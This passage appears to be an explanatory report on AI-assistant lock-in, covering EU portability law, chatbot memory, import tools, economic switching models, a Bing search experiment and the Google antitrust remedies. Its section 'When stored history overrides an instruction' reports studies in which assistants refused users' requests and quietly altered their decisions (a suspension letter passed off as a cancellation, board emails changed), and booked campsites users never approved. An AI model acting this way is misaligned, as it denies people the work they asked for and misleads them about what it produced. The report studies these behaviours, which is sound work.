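Nobody knows how many people use Article 20 of the GDPR, because the regulation does not require companies to report the requests they receive. It is also too early to judge the Data Act, since its ban on exit charges has not yet taken effect.

There is slightly more evidence for the DMA. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first assessment of the law, reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small ones, use the new portability tools. That figure does not show how many people moved their data or how many left a gatekeeper. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, includes among its examples tools that let people gather, manage and share their data from several platforms. Such tools may be useful to people who have no plan to leave any of those platforms.

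Users have responded more visibly to other parts of the DMA. Many refused when gatekeepers asked to combine their data across services, and some smaller browsers gained users after devices began showing people a choice of browser. In both cases a question appears on the screen, whereas to move their data, people have to know that they can, find the right tool and have somewhere to take it. The Commission says users are often unaware of what the law offers and some gatekeepers' designs are needlessly cumbersome. Under Article 20, a rival can also refuse the data. Its one-month deadline is far longer than the few days within which phone transfers affected prices.

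### Whether the rules cover AI assistants

The GDPR applies to AI assistants offered to people in the EU, but the DMA mostly does not. When the Commission published its review in April 2026, it had designated 23 services run by seven companies, none of which was an AI assistant. On 8 December it added Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services on the list, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. It does not appear to have designated any assistant since the review.

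The Commission could do so without a new law. The DMA already lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, and defines them as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that books a restaurant through another app fits this definition better than one that only answers questions. The Commission decided not to revise the DMA, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. AI features integral to a designated service such as Google Search already fall under the law. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services work with Android and share its search data.

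On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It had 159.1 million search users. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and publish reports. These duties do not give users a new way to take their chat history elsewhere.

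The Data Act covers much of the software that businesses rent online, probably including some AI services. It is less clear how the act applies to consumer chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would not extend any of these rights to more AI products. It would leave Article 20 unchanged and relax the Data Act's switching rules for contracts signed before the act applied, if they are for custom-made services or with smaller providers.

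An inferred profile counts as the user's data under some rights but not others. If an assistant infers from someone's messages that she is worried about money, that inference is her personal data, and she can ask to see it under the GDPR's right of access. But she did not provide it, so as regulators read Article 20, she is not entitled to a reusable copy. The Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse an access request if they can show that it is abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection. A company might try to use this to refuse people who want their profile so they can switch to another assistant.

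The regulators wrote their guidelines before AI assistants of this kind existed. The table applies their reasoning to a typical account.

| What the account may involve | Does Article 20 cover it? | Could a rival use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
| A note the user asked the assistant to remember | Yes | Yes |
| A log of when and how the person used the service | Yes | To some extent |
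| The assistant's replies | Unclear | Yes |
| A profile inferred from the messages | Probably not | Only in a readable form |
| Changes to the shared model after training on many people's chats | No | No |

### Why a learned profile is harder to move

A phone number is an address that every network interprets the same way. It is valuable because people know it, and they can keep using it whichever company provides the service. After a customer transfers the number, the new company can do everything with it that the old one could.

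An assistant may store what it has learned about a person partly as notes in plain language and partly as numerical data that only one company's software can read. Other information may not exist until a particular model rereads old conversations and draws a conclusion. Models can also interpret even a plain note differently. "Prefers short answers" may lead one model to write two paragraphs and another to write two sentences. The company may also argue that the profile is partly its own work and that transferring it would reveal how its product operates.

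The exclusion of inferred data may matter less for AI than for other products, though, because a rival can make its own inferences from the original conversations. Two million words of chat come to roughly 2.7 million tokens. At $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in 2025, a model could read all of it for about $5. Claude and Gemini already have tools for importing memory from other assistants. With a complete history, a user could probably avoid much of the work of starting again. But companies do not have to keep data just so that users can move it later, so an old history may have gaps.

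Users who export their data cannot transfer the benefits of *across-user learning*, in which a product improves for everyone using pooled data from all its customers. Data portability therefore does not reduce the advantage this learning gives an assistant with many users.

### One-time export and continuing interoperability

An export only includes data up to the day it is made. If someone exports their history to a new assistant in January but keeps using the old one, the new one will be missing five months of their history by June. *Interoperability*, the ability of rival services to work together continuously, would keep both up to date. It would also make *multihoming*, the use of two or more competing services at the same time, more practical. Article 6(9) of the DMA lets data keep flowing out of the gatekeeper's service but does not require the two services to work together.

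Moving a phone number is a one-time transfer, but it worked so well because phone companies already connected calls to each other's networks. A customer who switched companies could still call everyone they knew. People who leave a social network with a file of their old posts cannot do the same, because their friends are still on the old network.

The DMA addresses this problem for messaging. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger must connect with other messaging services on request, and BirdyChat was one of the first to connect with WhatsApp. In its review, the Commission considered a similar rule for social networks and decided it was too early. A study it commissioned found that social networks were technically harder to connect than messaging services, and that few users or businesses wanted them connected.

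The US state of Utah has gone further. Its Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 with a start date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users take their posts and connections elsewhere, and to provide open interfaces through which other services can continue to exchange this data with the user's permission. As enacted, the act covered social media but not chatbots. It is too new to show whether it will lead people to switch services more often.

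People mostly use an AI assistant alone, so a good export could help them more than it would help someone leaving a social network. The export is less useful once the assistant works with the person's email, calendar and files, because a list of those connections does not include the permissions behind them. This problem is larger for workplace AI. The Commission found something similar in cloud computing, where proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave Amazon or Microsoft. Abolishing exit charges will not solve that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that Teresa Ribera, the competition chief, said the DMA's interoperability duty could extend to the cloud.

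### Privacy and security

One objection to moving data is that it often concerns other people. A chat history may contain a friend's illness or a colleague's salary, and neither person agreed to the transfer. A well-known example is Facebook, which let outside apps collect data about users' friends. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook later said that the quiz's developer might have improperly shared the data of up to 87 million people with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

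The Article 29 Working Party says the new company may keep only the data it needs. If someone moves their emails to an archive, for example, the archive has no need to process the contact details of everyone who wrote to them. This rule is harder to apply to an assistant, which may need to know about a friend's illness to give useful advice. Moving the data also leaves the original in place, so both companies hold the friend's information unless the user asks the first one to delete it.

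Theft is a more immediate risk. Criminals have transferred victims' phone numbers to their own phones to receive the security codes that banks send by text message. An attacker who got into an AI account could export years of private conversations at once. The usual safeguard is to check the user's identity again before a transfer, and in 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile companies to do this more securely. Such checks can be quick, but a company that made every user wait for weeks in the name of security would probably lose few customers, given what Lyons found about slow transfers.

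Continuous access is riskier than a single export because it can go on long after the user has forgotten about it. Permissions that expire after a few months and cover only the data the new service needs would reduce the risk without blocking the transfer.

Privacy rules can also keep products from improving. Ribera Martínez (2026) argues in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* that bans on combining data across services suit language models badly, because they cut off data the models need to get better. The article proposes that regulators instead accept privacy-preserving techniques that meet measurable standards, on the grounds that this could counter lock-in while keeping useful data available. This criticism concerns limits on how a company uses data it already holds, and it is weaker against portability, since the company a user leaves can usually keep its copy and go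 on learning from it.

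## ChatGPT's memory and the tools for moving it

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all save what a user tells them and use it in later conversations. This is a clear example of within-user learning, and a rival starts without that record. Since March 2026, Anthropic and Google have offered tools that copy part of the record from other assistants.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model does not change when somebody chats with it. It writes each reply from the text it receives, so it can't use anything from earlier conversations unless other software adds it to that text. An assistant's memory is the software that saves information about the user, selects some of it, and sends it to the model with the next question.

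ChatGPT's first version of memory was a list of saved facts. If a user wrote "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", ChatGPT added a line to the list. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The list is separate from the chats, so deleting the chat about Singapore doesn't delete the saved line.

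Software can also pick out facts that nobody asked it to save. *MemBubble* (2026), a study of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, includes a prompt that tells a model to extract lasting information about the user from a conversation. This can include their job, tastes, long-term goals and traits the model can infer. The model must ignore passing moods and one-off requests, and be able to support each item with a quotation from the user.

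Another method is to search old chats. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, if someone once said they liked Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch. Such systems commonly look for text close in meaning to the new question. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a close match can still be the wrong thing to bring up.

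ChatGPT's memory now relies mainly on a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". It goes through many conversations and writes a summary of what seems worth knowing about the user. It can also update the summary, so that after a July trip "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went to Singapore". The old list would have kept the outdated line until somebody removed it.

In the last step, the software adds the selected memories to the conversation. The user sees only their own question, but the model also receives these memories and the company's instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives two versions of such instructions. One tells the model to use memories only where they are relevant. The other makes a personalised answer the primary goal and tells the model to look for connections to the user even in factual questions. A company could therefore make an assistant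 seem to know a user better by rewriting a few lines of these instructions, without learning anything new about them.

ChatGPT's memory can save users work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for an underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to figure out which parts fit together. With memory, it takes into account the user's camera, housing and two flashes, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that the trigger probably won't work with both flashes.

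### Memory releases since 2024

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI launches saved memories in ChatGPT |
| November 2024 | Google lets paying Gemini subscribers save facts |
| February 2025 | Google lets paying subscribers' Gemini draw on past chats |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on all past chats and introduces the first version of dreaming |
| September and October 2025 | Anthropic gives Claude a memory, first for workplace customers and then for individual subscribers |
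| March 2026 | Anthropic extends memory to free users and launches an import tool; Google launches its own import tools |
| June 2026 | OpenAI launches a new memory system built on dreaming |

The April 2025 change to ChatGPT's memory mattered most for switching, because ChatGPT began to build profiles of users who had never asked it to remember anything. *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, dates the change to 10 April.

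The new system arrived on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, it raised ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about a user from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them dreaming too, so they can now build up the same kind of record as subscribers.

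ChatGPT's memory may also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it holds, but the summary omits some details. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but it may not show everything that shaped the reply. A user who wants to take the record elsewhere therefore cannot see all of it.

### A model of products that learn

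*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two sellers whose products improve as they learn from customers. Each product has a basic value plus a learned value that rises with use, up to a ceiling. In across-user learning, the learned value depends on how many customers the seller has served, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better because more people drive with it. In within-user learning, the learned value depends on how often the seller has served a particular customer, as with a thermostat that learns one household's habits.

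Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows as the customer uses the product. In an invented example, what an assistant has learned about a user is worth nothing to her in the first year, $60 in the second, $90 in the third and $100 in every later year. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. After three years, she considers a rival that is equally good but knows nothing about her. If she switches, she gives up $100 in the first year, $40 in the second and $10 in the third, or 100 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.81 × 10 = $144.10 in today's money.

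| Years with the first assistant | Learned value in the coming year | Discounted loss from starting again | How much better a rival must be, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $60 | $95.10 | $9.51 |
| 2 | $90 | $134.10 | $13.41 |
| 3 or more | $100 | $144.10 | $14.41 |

The last column follows from Hagiu and Wright's main equation, in which the rival wins if

rival's yearly advantage in basic value ≥ (1 − δ) × (discounted learned value if she stays − discounted learned value if she switches)

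where δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The learned value is worth $1,000 in total if she stays and $855.90 if she switches, and 0.1 × 144.10 is $14.41.

In the baseline model, the seller who creates the most total value over time wins the customer, which is socially optimal. If the rival is better by $10 a year, the user stays, which is efficient because the record is worth more than the rival's advantage, but she moves if the rival is better by $20 a year. A rival with good prospects can afford a low price at the start, and a user who looks ahead will accept a few poor years for better ones later.

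The winner also earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. Suppose the two products differ only in what they have learned. If the leader's $100 annual advantage comes from learning about this user alone, it can charge her only $14.41 a year above its costs, or $144.10 in total, because she could teach the rival instead. If the same advantage came from pooled data, she could not close the gap by switching on her own. The rival's product would remain worth $100 less to her every year, so the leader could charge $100 a year above its costs, or $1,000 in total.

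The user gets this protection only if she looks ahead. According to Hagiu and Wright, when customers compare only what the products offer today, a seller with within-user learning does as well as one with across-user learning. In the example, a short-sighted user would pay the full $100 a year. Allcott and colleagues found that people seem to overlook the habits they form on social media, so they may well overlook the effects of within-user learning too.

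Less intuitively, they find that a data-sharing rule can leave the user worse off. Suppose everybody knows that the leader will have to give the rival this user's full record in a year. She ends up $44.10 better off if the two products are otherwise equally good, but $45.90 worse off if the rival is better by $10 a year. Without the rule, that better rival would offer her up to $45.90 off the first year's price to start learning about her, and the leader would have to match the offer to keep her. With the rule, the rival will get the record anyway and has no reason to offer the discount. Total value still rises by $90 because she eventually moves to the better product, but the sellers gain more than that, at her expense.

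### Where chatbots differ from the model

The sellers in the model can charge each customer a different price based on her history with both of them. AI companies mostly charge everyone on a plan the same price, and many users pay nothing. A rival whose product is already free cannot easily cut its price by another $45.90, so the early discounts that data sharing would weaken may not exist. The argument against sharing is therefore weaker for chatbots than for the products Hagiu and Wright had in mind.

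The model also assumes that customers use one product at a time and know exactly how much each will improve. Someone who uses two assistants teaches both, which makes either one easier to drop. Few people could say what a chatbot's memory will be worth to them in three years. A losing seller in the model can also wait indefinitely for another chance because it has no fixed costs, whereas an AI company has to keep paying for new AI models.

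Chatbots also combine learning about each user with learning from all users, and Hagiu and Wright show that this can lead to a worse outcome even when both products are free. Each user wants to settle with one assistant, because it will learn about her, and wants it to be the one everybody else will improve. Suppose both assistants are new, the user's own learning curve is as above, and pooled learning is worth $20 a year. If people expect each other to choose the better-known assistant, the rival could be better by almost $18 a year and still attract nobody.

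In a later policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue that regulators should worry less about lock-in from data than about ordinary network effects, like those of a social network, because a company that lacks data can often buy some or write better algorithms. That is a fair point about pooled data, but a rival can get one person's three years of conversations only from that person or from the company that holds them.

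In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, calling AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created and arguing that an assistant's value grows more than proportionally as its memory deepens. The essay offers no measurements. If Brcic is right, long-standing users would find it harder and harder to leave, whereas in the example above, two-thirds of the switching cost builds up in the first year and later use adds little.

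### Copying memory into Claude and Gemini

Anthropic launched its import tool on 2 March 2026 and Google followed on 26 March, according to MemoryBase's *How to Share Context Between ChatGPT and Claude (2026 Methods)* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells its own memory tool. Both tools work without cooperation from the company whose product the memories come from.

To move to Claude, a user copies a prompt that Anthropic provides and pastes it into the old assistant. The prompt, given in full in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, is a request for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations, with dates where available and in the user's own words where possible. It covers personal details, projects, tools, corrections, and instructions about tone and format, with an instruction not to summarise or omit anything. The user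 then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that the user can review.

Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and says Claude may not always take in what the user imports. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed its memory mainly for work. Someone who had told ChatGPT about a divorce or a food allergy might have to add it to Claude's memory by hand.

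Google's tool uses a copied prompt in the same way, but can also import old conversations. The user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. Sanglaji (2026) says in *Make the switch* that users can then search and continue their old conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that the download can take up to a day to arrive, and that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

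| What a user has built up in ChatGPT | Import to Claude | Import to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts and instructions | Those ChatGPT writes out, though some personal details may drop out | Those ChatGPT writes out |
| Inferences about the user | Only those ChatGPT writes out | Those ChatGPT writes out, and perhaps others from the old chats |
| Old conversations | No | Yes |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT and connections to other apps | No | No |

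The copied prompt relies on a language model to write the export, and the model may leave things out. Anthropic's prompt includes a question about whether the list is complete, but the same model answers it. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests setting ChatGPT to its slower "thinking" mode to get a more thorough summary, so the quality of the export can depend on the setting. Users cannot easily check the export from their own memory because they will have forgotten much of what they typed. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a company gains power over its customers when it can recall a shared history and they cannot. One of their remedies is to give both sides equal access to the record.

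Even a partial import could greatly reduce the loss from switching. In the example above, the user loses $144.10 by starting again with a rival after three years. If the import gives the rival as much as it would have learned in one year, she loses $49, and if it gives the equivalent of two years, she loses $10. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an old assistant's usefulness these tools recover.

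Google's tool is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Europeans have a legal right to take their data to another service, but they cannot use the most complete tool for importing it into an assistant.

### Why challengers build import tools

Sanglaji, a product manager for the Gemini app, explains the reason for the import tools: "starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel daunting". According to Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature*, ChatGPT had an advantage because it came first, and people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history. Google was still promoting the tools on 19 November 2026 in a post, *ICYMI* (2026).

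A company with fewer users has more to gain when switching becomes easier. Suppose a leader has 80 million users, a challenger has 10 million, and easier transfers would lead another 2% of each company's users to switch to the other. The leader would lose 1.6 million users and gain 200,000. An import tool helps the challenger even more, because it makes joining easier without making it easier to leave. Anthropic does tell users how to get their memories out of Claude, by asking Claude to write them out word for word, but it loses little by doing so, since users could do the same with any assistant.

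A market leader also has some reason to make leaving easy. People may be more willing to tell an assistant about their work and lives if they know they can take the record elsewhere. But this benefit is spread over future users and hard to measure, while a user who leaves shows up in the next month's figures.

OpenAI lets people with personal accounts download their chats, and Google's import tool uses that download. OpenAI does not appear to offer a similar tool for bringing in memories from Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload an exported file to a new conversation for ChatGPT to consult, but that this does not recreate the old chats. Memories, custom instructions and settings do not move either. These limits apply to people moving between ChatGPT accounts, when OpenAI is not losing a customer, so they may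 have more to do with OpenAI's priorities than with a plan to keep people in. Customers on its Business and Enterprise plans cannot export their data through ChatGPT's settings.

A company can also change how memory works after people have come to rely on it. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that the explicit list of saved memories was a big reason they had stayed with ChatGPT instead of choosing Claude or another assistant. They found the move to an automatic summary very disruptive. This is one person's complaint, and OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list, but the change resembles an airline devaluing miles that customers have already earned.

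### When stored history overrides an instruction

A record of the past can also get in the way when a user changes their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied cases where an assistant's picture of a user led it to resist or alter the user's current request.

Yang first collected 118 public reports of assistants that brought up past conversations, resisted requests or otherwise mishandled what users wanted. In one, the assistant refused a user's request for a last image prompt. It called the requests procrastination and pointed out that the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Such reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

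The second study tested six models, each in 45 conversations. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the earlier removal of an employee called Alex, then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion, either an email offering Alex the job back or an announcement ruling out any return. The models produced the requested message in 197 of 270 cases. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the history accounts for the difference in those models. Of the messages the models produced after a conversation, 71 contained changes the user had not asked for, such as an added apology.

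In another test, a founder discussed plans to take the company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email reporting that decision. Another 45 withheld the email, and 36 replaced the decision with something else, such as a pause in the plans.

| Model | Alex: messages delivered (of 45) | Delivered messages with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / altered decision / withheld (of 15) |
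|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

Some of this resistance may be sensible. The simulated users reversed an important decision without giving a reason, and when Claude refused to deliver, it usually asked them to explain or reconsider, as a good human assistant might. Writing an email that quietly announces a different decision is harder to defend.

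The third study tested how people react to each kind of interference. Yang gave 360 American adults a fictional $10,000 investment, which they first defended in a letter and later decided to withdraw. They then asked an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had written in advance, for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 88.3% sent the letter. When it openly resisted, between 46.8% and 59.6% did. In another group, the assistant supplied a letter that suspended the investment instead of canceling it, without telling them, and 45 of 60 people (75%) sent it. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People in this group found their assistant no pushier than did people whose assistant had complied.

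The 75% probably overstates how many people the letter misled. Even when the assistant complied, 43.3% of participants later said they would rather suspend than cancel, so some who sent the suspension letter may have been content with it. Participants also could not edit the letter themselves. Both experiments used the history of a single long conversation. Yang considers it plausible that memory carried between conversations has the same effect, but did not test this.

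Other research does look at stored memory, and finds related problems. *Beyond Similarity* found that models gave in to a user's existing beliefs in 19.3% of tests without memory and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that memory kept in files helped an assistant track changes in a user's preferences, but not tell work from private life. In one case, a user's request in a personal session to do one task at a time carried over into work. People interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) made similar complaints about AI companions. One said their companion treated them as an introvert in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing.

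Memory can record a preference the user never had. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant offered to book campsites automatically, and the user never agreed. Once the offer was in memory, all three models tested booked campsites anyway.

These findings suggest that learning sometimes makes a product worse, especially for people whose lives have changed, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's model it never does. Someone who has just left a law firm to teach may get better help from an assistant that knows nothing about them than from one that still treats them as a lawyer. For that person, memory makes leaving more attractive, and importing the old record would carry the problem over to the new assistant.

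One remedy is to label suggestions that the user never accepted. In the campsite case, such a label was enough to make DeepSeek and Qwen ask before booking, though Gemini still made the booking. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice assistant, describes a system that always ranks the user's current request above stored preferences. The system keeps what users have said separate from what it has inferred about them, and adds an inference to the profile only after several sessions support it. That separation would also make a record easier to move, because a user could check the inferences before taking them to another assistant.

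## Search defaults, chatbot switching and why users stay

Retention figures don't show why users stay. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may stay because of what it has stored about them, because they prefer its answers, because opening it has become a habit, because they have never thought about switching, or because they have never tried a rival.

The right response depends on why users stay. People who stay because the product is better need no help. A right to move data helps people who would otherwise lose years of history, but not those who have never considered leaving. A prompt to choose between products might help that second group, and a free trial might help people who wrongly think the rivals are worse. Habit is harder to address, because people may be content with it.

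Economists have separated some of the reasons users stay with a search engine. Google and Bing are both free, and switching between them takes a few clicks in the browser's settings, yet Google has about 90% of the world market.

### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with American desktop users recruited in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded which search engine each person used for the next two months. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups.

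| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% in the last week |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 22% in the last week |
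| Changed default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% from the fourth week |

The shares for the paid trial and the changed default include people who turned the money down.

When the researchers asked people to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing, so the effort of changing a setting was not what had kept the others with Google. Of the people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it once they could choose freely. In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

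In the changed-default group, 81% accepted the $10. Two months later, 46% of them were still using Bing, although the payment had covered only two days. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31% during that time, while offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Many Google users are nearly indifferent between the two, but a sizeable minority would want much more than $25 to give up Google for two weeks.

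### Separating inattention from beliefs

The researchers' model of the market comes down to one equation:

share using the rival = share who ever pay attention × share of those who think the rival is better by more than the cost of switching

People who have never used the rival may misjudge its quality, but in the model they learn its actual quality after two weeks of use. Each of the three obstacles (switching costs, mistaken beliefs and inattention) is then visible in a different comparison between groups.

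People in the active-choice and control groups knew equally little about Bing, but the active-choice group had to think about which search engine to use and had help with the settings. The two groups' results were almost identical, so the switching cost estimated with the model is less than half a cent per two weeks.

People in the active-choice and paid-trial groups had the same free choice and the same help making it. They differed only in that many in the paid-trial group had just used Bing for two weeks, so the gap between 2.5% and 22% measures the effect of that experience.

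Comparing the paid trial with the changed default shows the effect of inattention. Many people in both groups had used Bing, but the researchers asked only the paid-trial group to choose again. If everyone who preferred Google had gone back to it unprompted, Bing's final share should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, it was 40% in the changed-default group and 22% in the paid-trial group. Part of that gap may exist because more people accepted the two-day offer, but among those who took the money and met its conditions, Bing's share was still 46% with the changed default and 35% with the paid trial. Using a model, the researchers estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice and that the rest have an 82% chance of noticing it in any two-week period.

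The Bing users in the experiment behaved differently. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, 14% moved to Google, and paying other Bing users to try Google first produced no more switching. They seem to have already known what Google was like. The result is rough because there were only 65 of them, but it fits the idea that a market leader benefits from being the product everyone has tried.

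The experiment does not separate learning from habit. People may value Bing more after using it because they learned it was better than they thought, or because getting used to it changed their preferences. Allcott and colleagues can treat the two alike because the predicted market shares come out nearly the same either way. The difference matters for dependence. If two weeks are enough to get used to Bing, then ten years of Google have presumably had the same effect, and some of the apparent preference for Google is habit.

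Another part of the experiment suggests that people react little to quality. The extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for half of those offered $10. This group rated Bing lower than other participants did, but Bing's later share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If people barely react when results get worse, high retention is weak evidence that a product is good.

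The participants were paid survey-takers, who may be more willing than most people to change their habits for $10. The experiment did not include phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, whose parent company owns Bing, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### What would change Google's share

The researchers then used the model to simulate several policies for the American desktop market.

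| Simulated change | Google's share | Average gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Users of every browser must choose | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
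| Everyone is attentive and well informed, and switching is free | 75.8% | $5.92 |

Making everyone choose a search engine leaves Google's share slightly higher, yet it brings 92% of the gain that would come from removing every obstacle. Nearly all of that gain goes to people who use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, and would prefer Google but haven't switched. A policy can therefore help users substantially without reducing the leader's market share, while one that halves that share can leave them much worse off. Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if every obstacle were removed. By this estimate, most of its users prefer it, though habit may be part of the reason.

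Making Bing the default for two weeks and then letting users choose is the best option for competition, and it doesn't leave users worse off. It works because people try Bing before they decide. But it would be awkward to run, since a regulator would have to require every new computer to start with a search engine that most people don't want.

### The court ruling on Google

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through its contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers. The court set out remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025.

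The court banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. It let Google keep paying for placement, because ending the payments could badly hurt the companies that receive them. Google does not have to sell Chrome or show people a choice of search engines, but it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The judgment lasts six years.

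Generative AI had played almost no part in the original trial. The court included it in the rules because chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and it did not want Google to repeat its conduct in a new market. Google asked for looser rules that would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker unless the phone also carried Gemini. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the final judgment, a second opinion issued on 5 December 2025, rejected this proposal and applied the same limits to Gemini as to Search. The rules cover AI products that have answering questions on a wide range of topics as a main function, so they exclude the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail. Distribution contracts must also end after one year, although Google had wanted longer contracts that partners could leave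 annually.

The experiment supports the court's decision on choice screens, which barely changed Google's share in the simulations. The results for data sharing are less encouraging. Allcott and colleagues estimate that with Google's data on searches and clicks, Bing's users would click the top result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%, though they call this part of their work more speculative. The estimate also leaves out the web index data that the court ordered Google to share. A newcomer might gain more than Bing, which already has plenty of data. OpenAI could be one recipient, since the court named it, along with Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a company that would have no trouble requalifying each year.

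The one-year limit on default contracts could matter more if a rival wins one, because people would then use something other than Google by default. But Google can still outbid the others every year.

Both sides have appealed. The federal government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google will otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out and says it competed on merit (brief quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December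 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

If the government wins on payments, the result might resemble the simulation in which Bing becomes the default everywhere. That would open the market, but the average user would lose about $73 a year, mostly because inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would end up using Bing.

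### How many people use more than one chatbot

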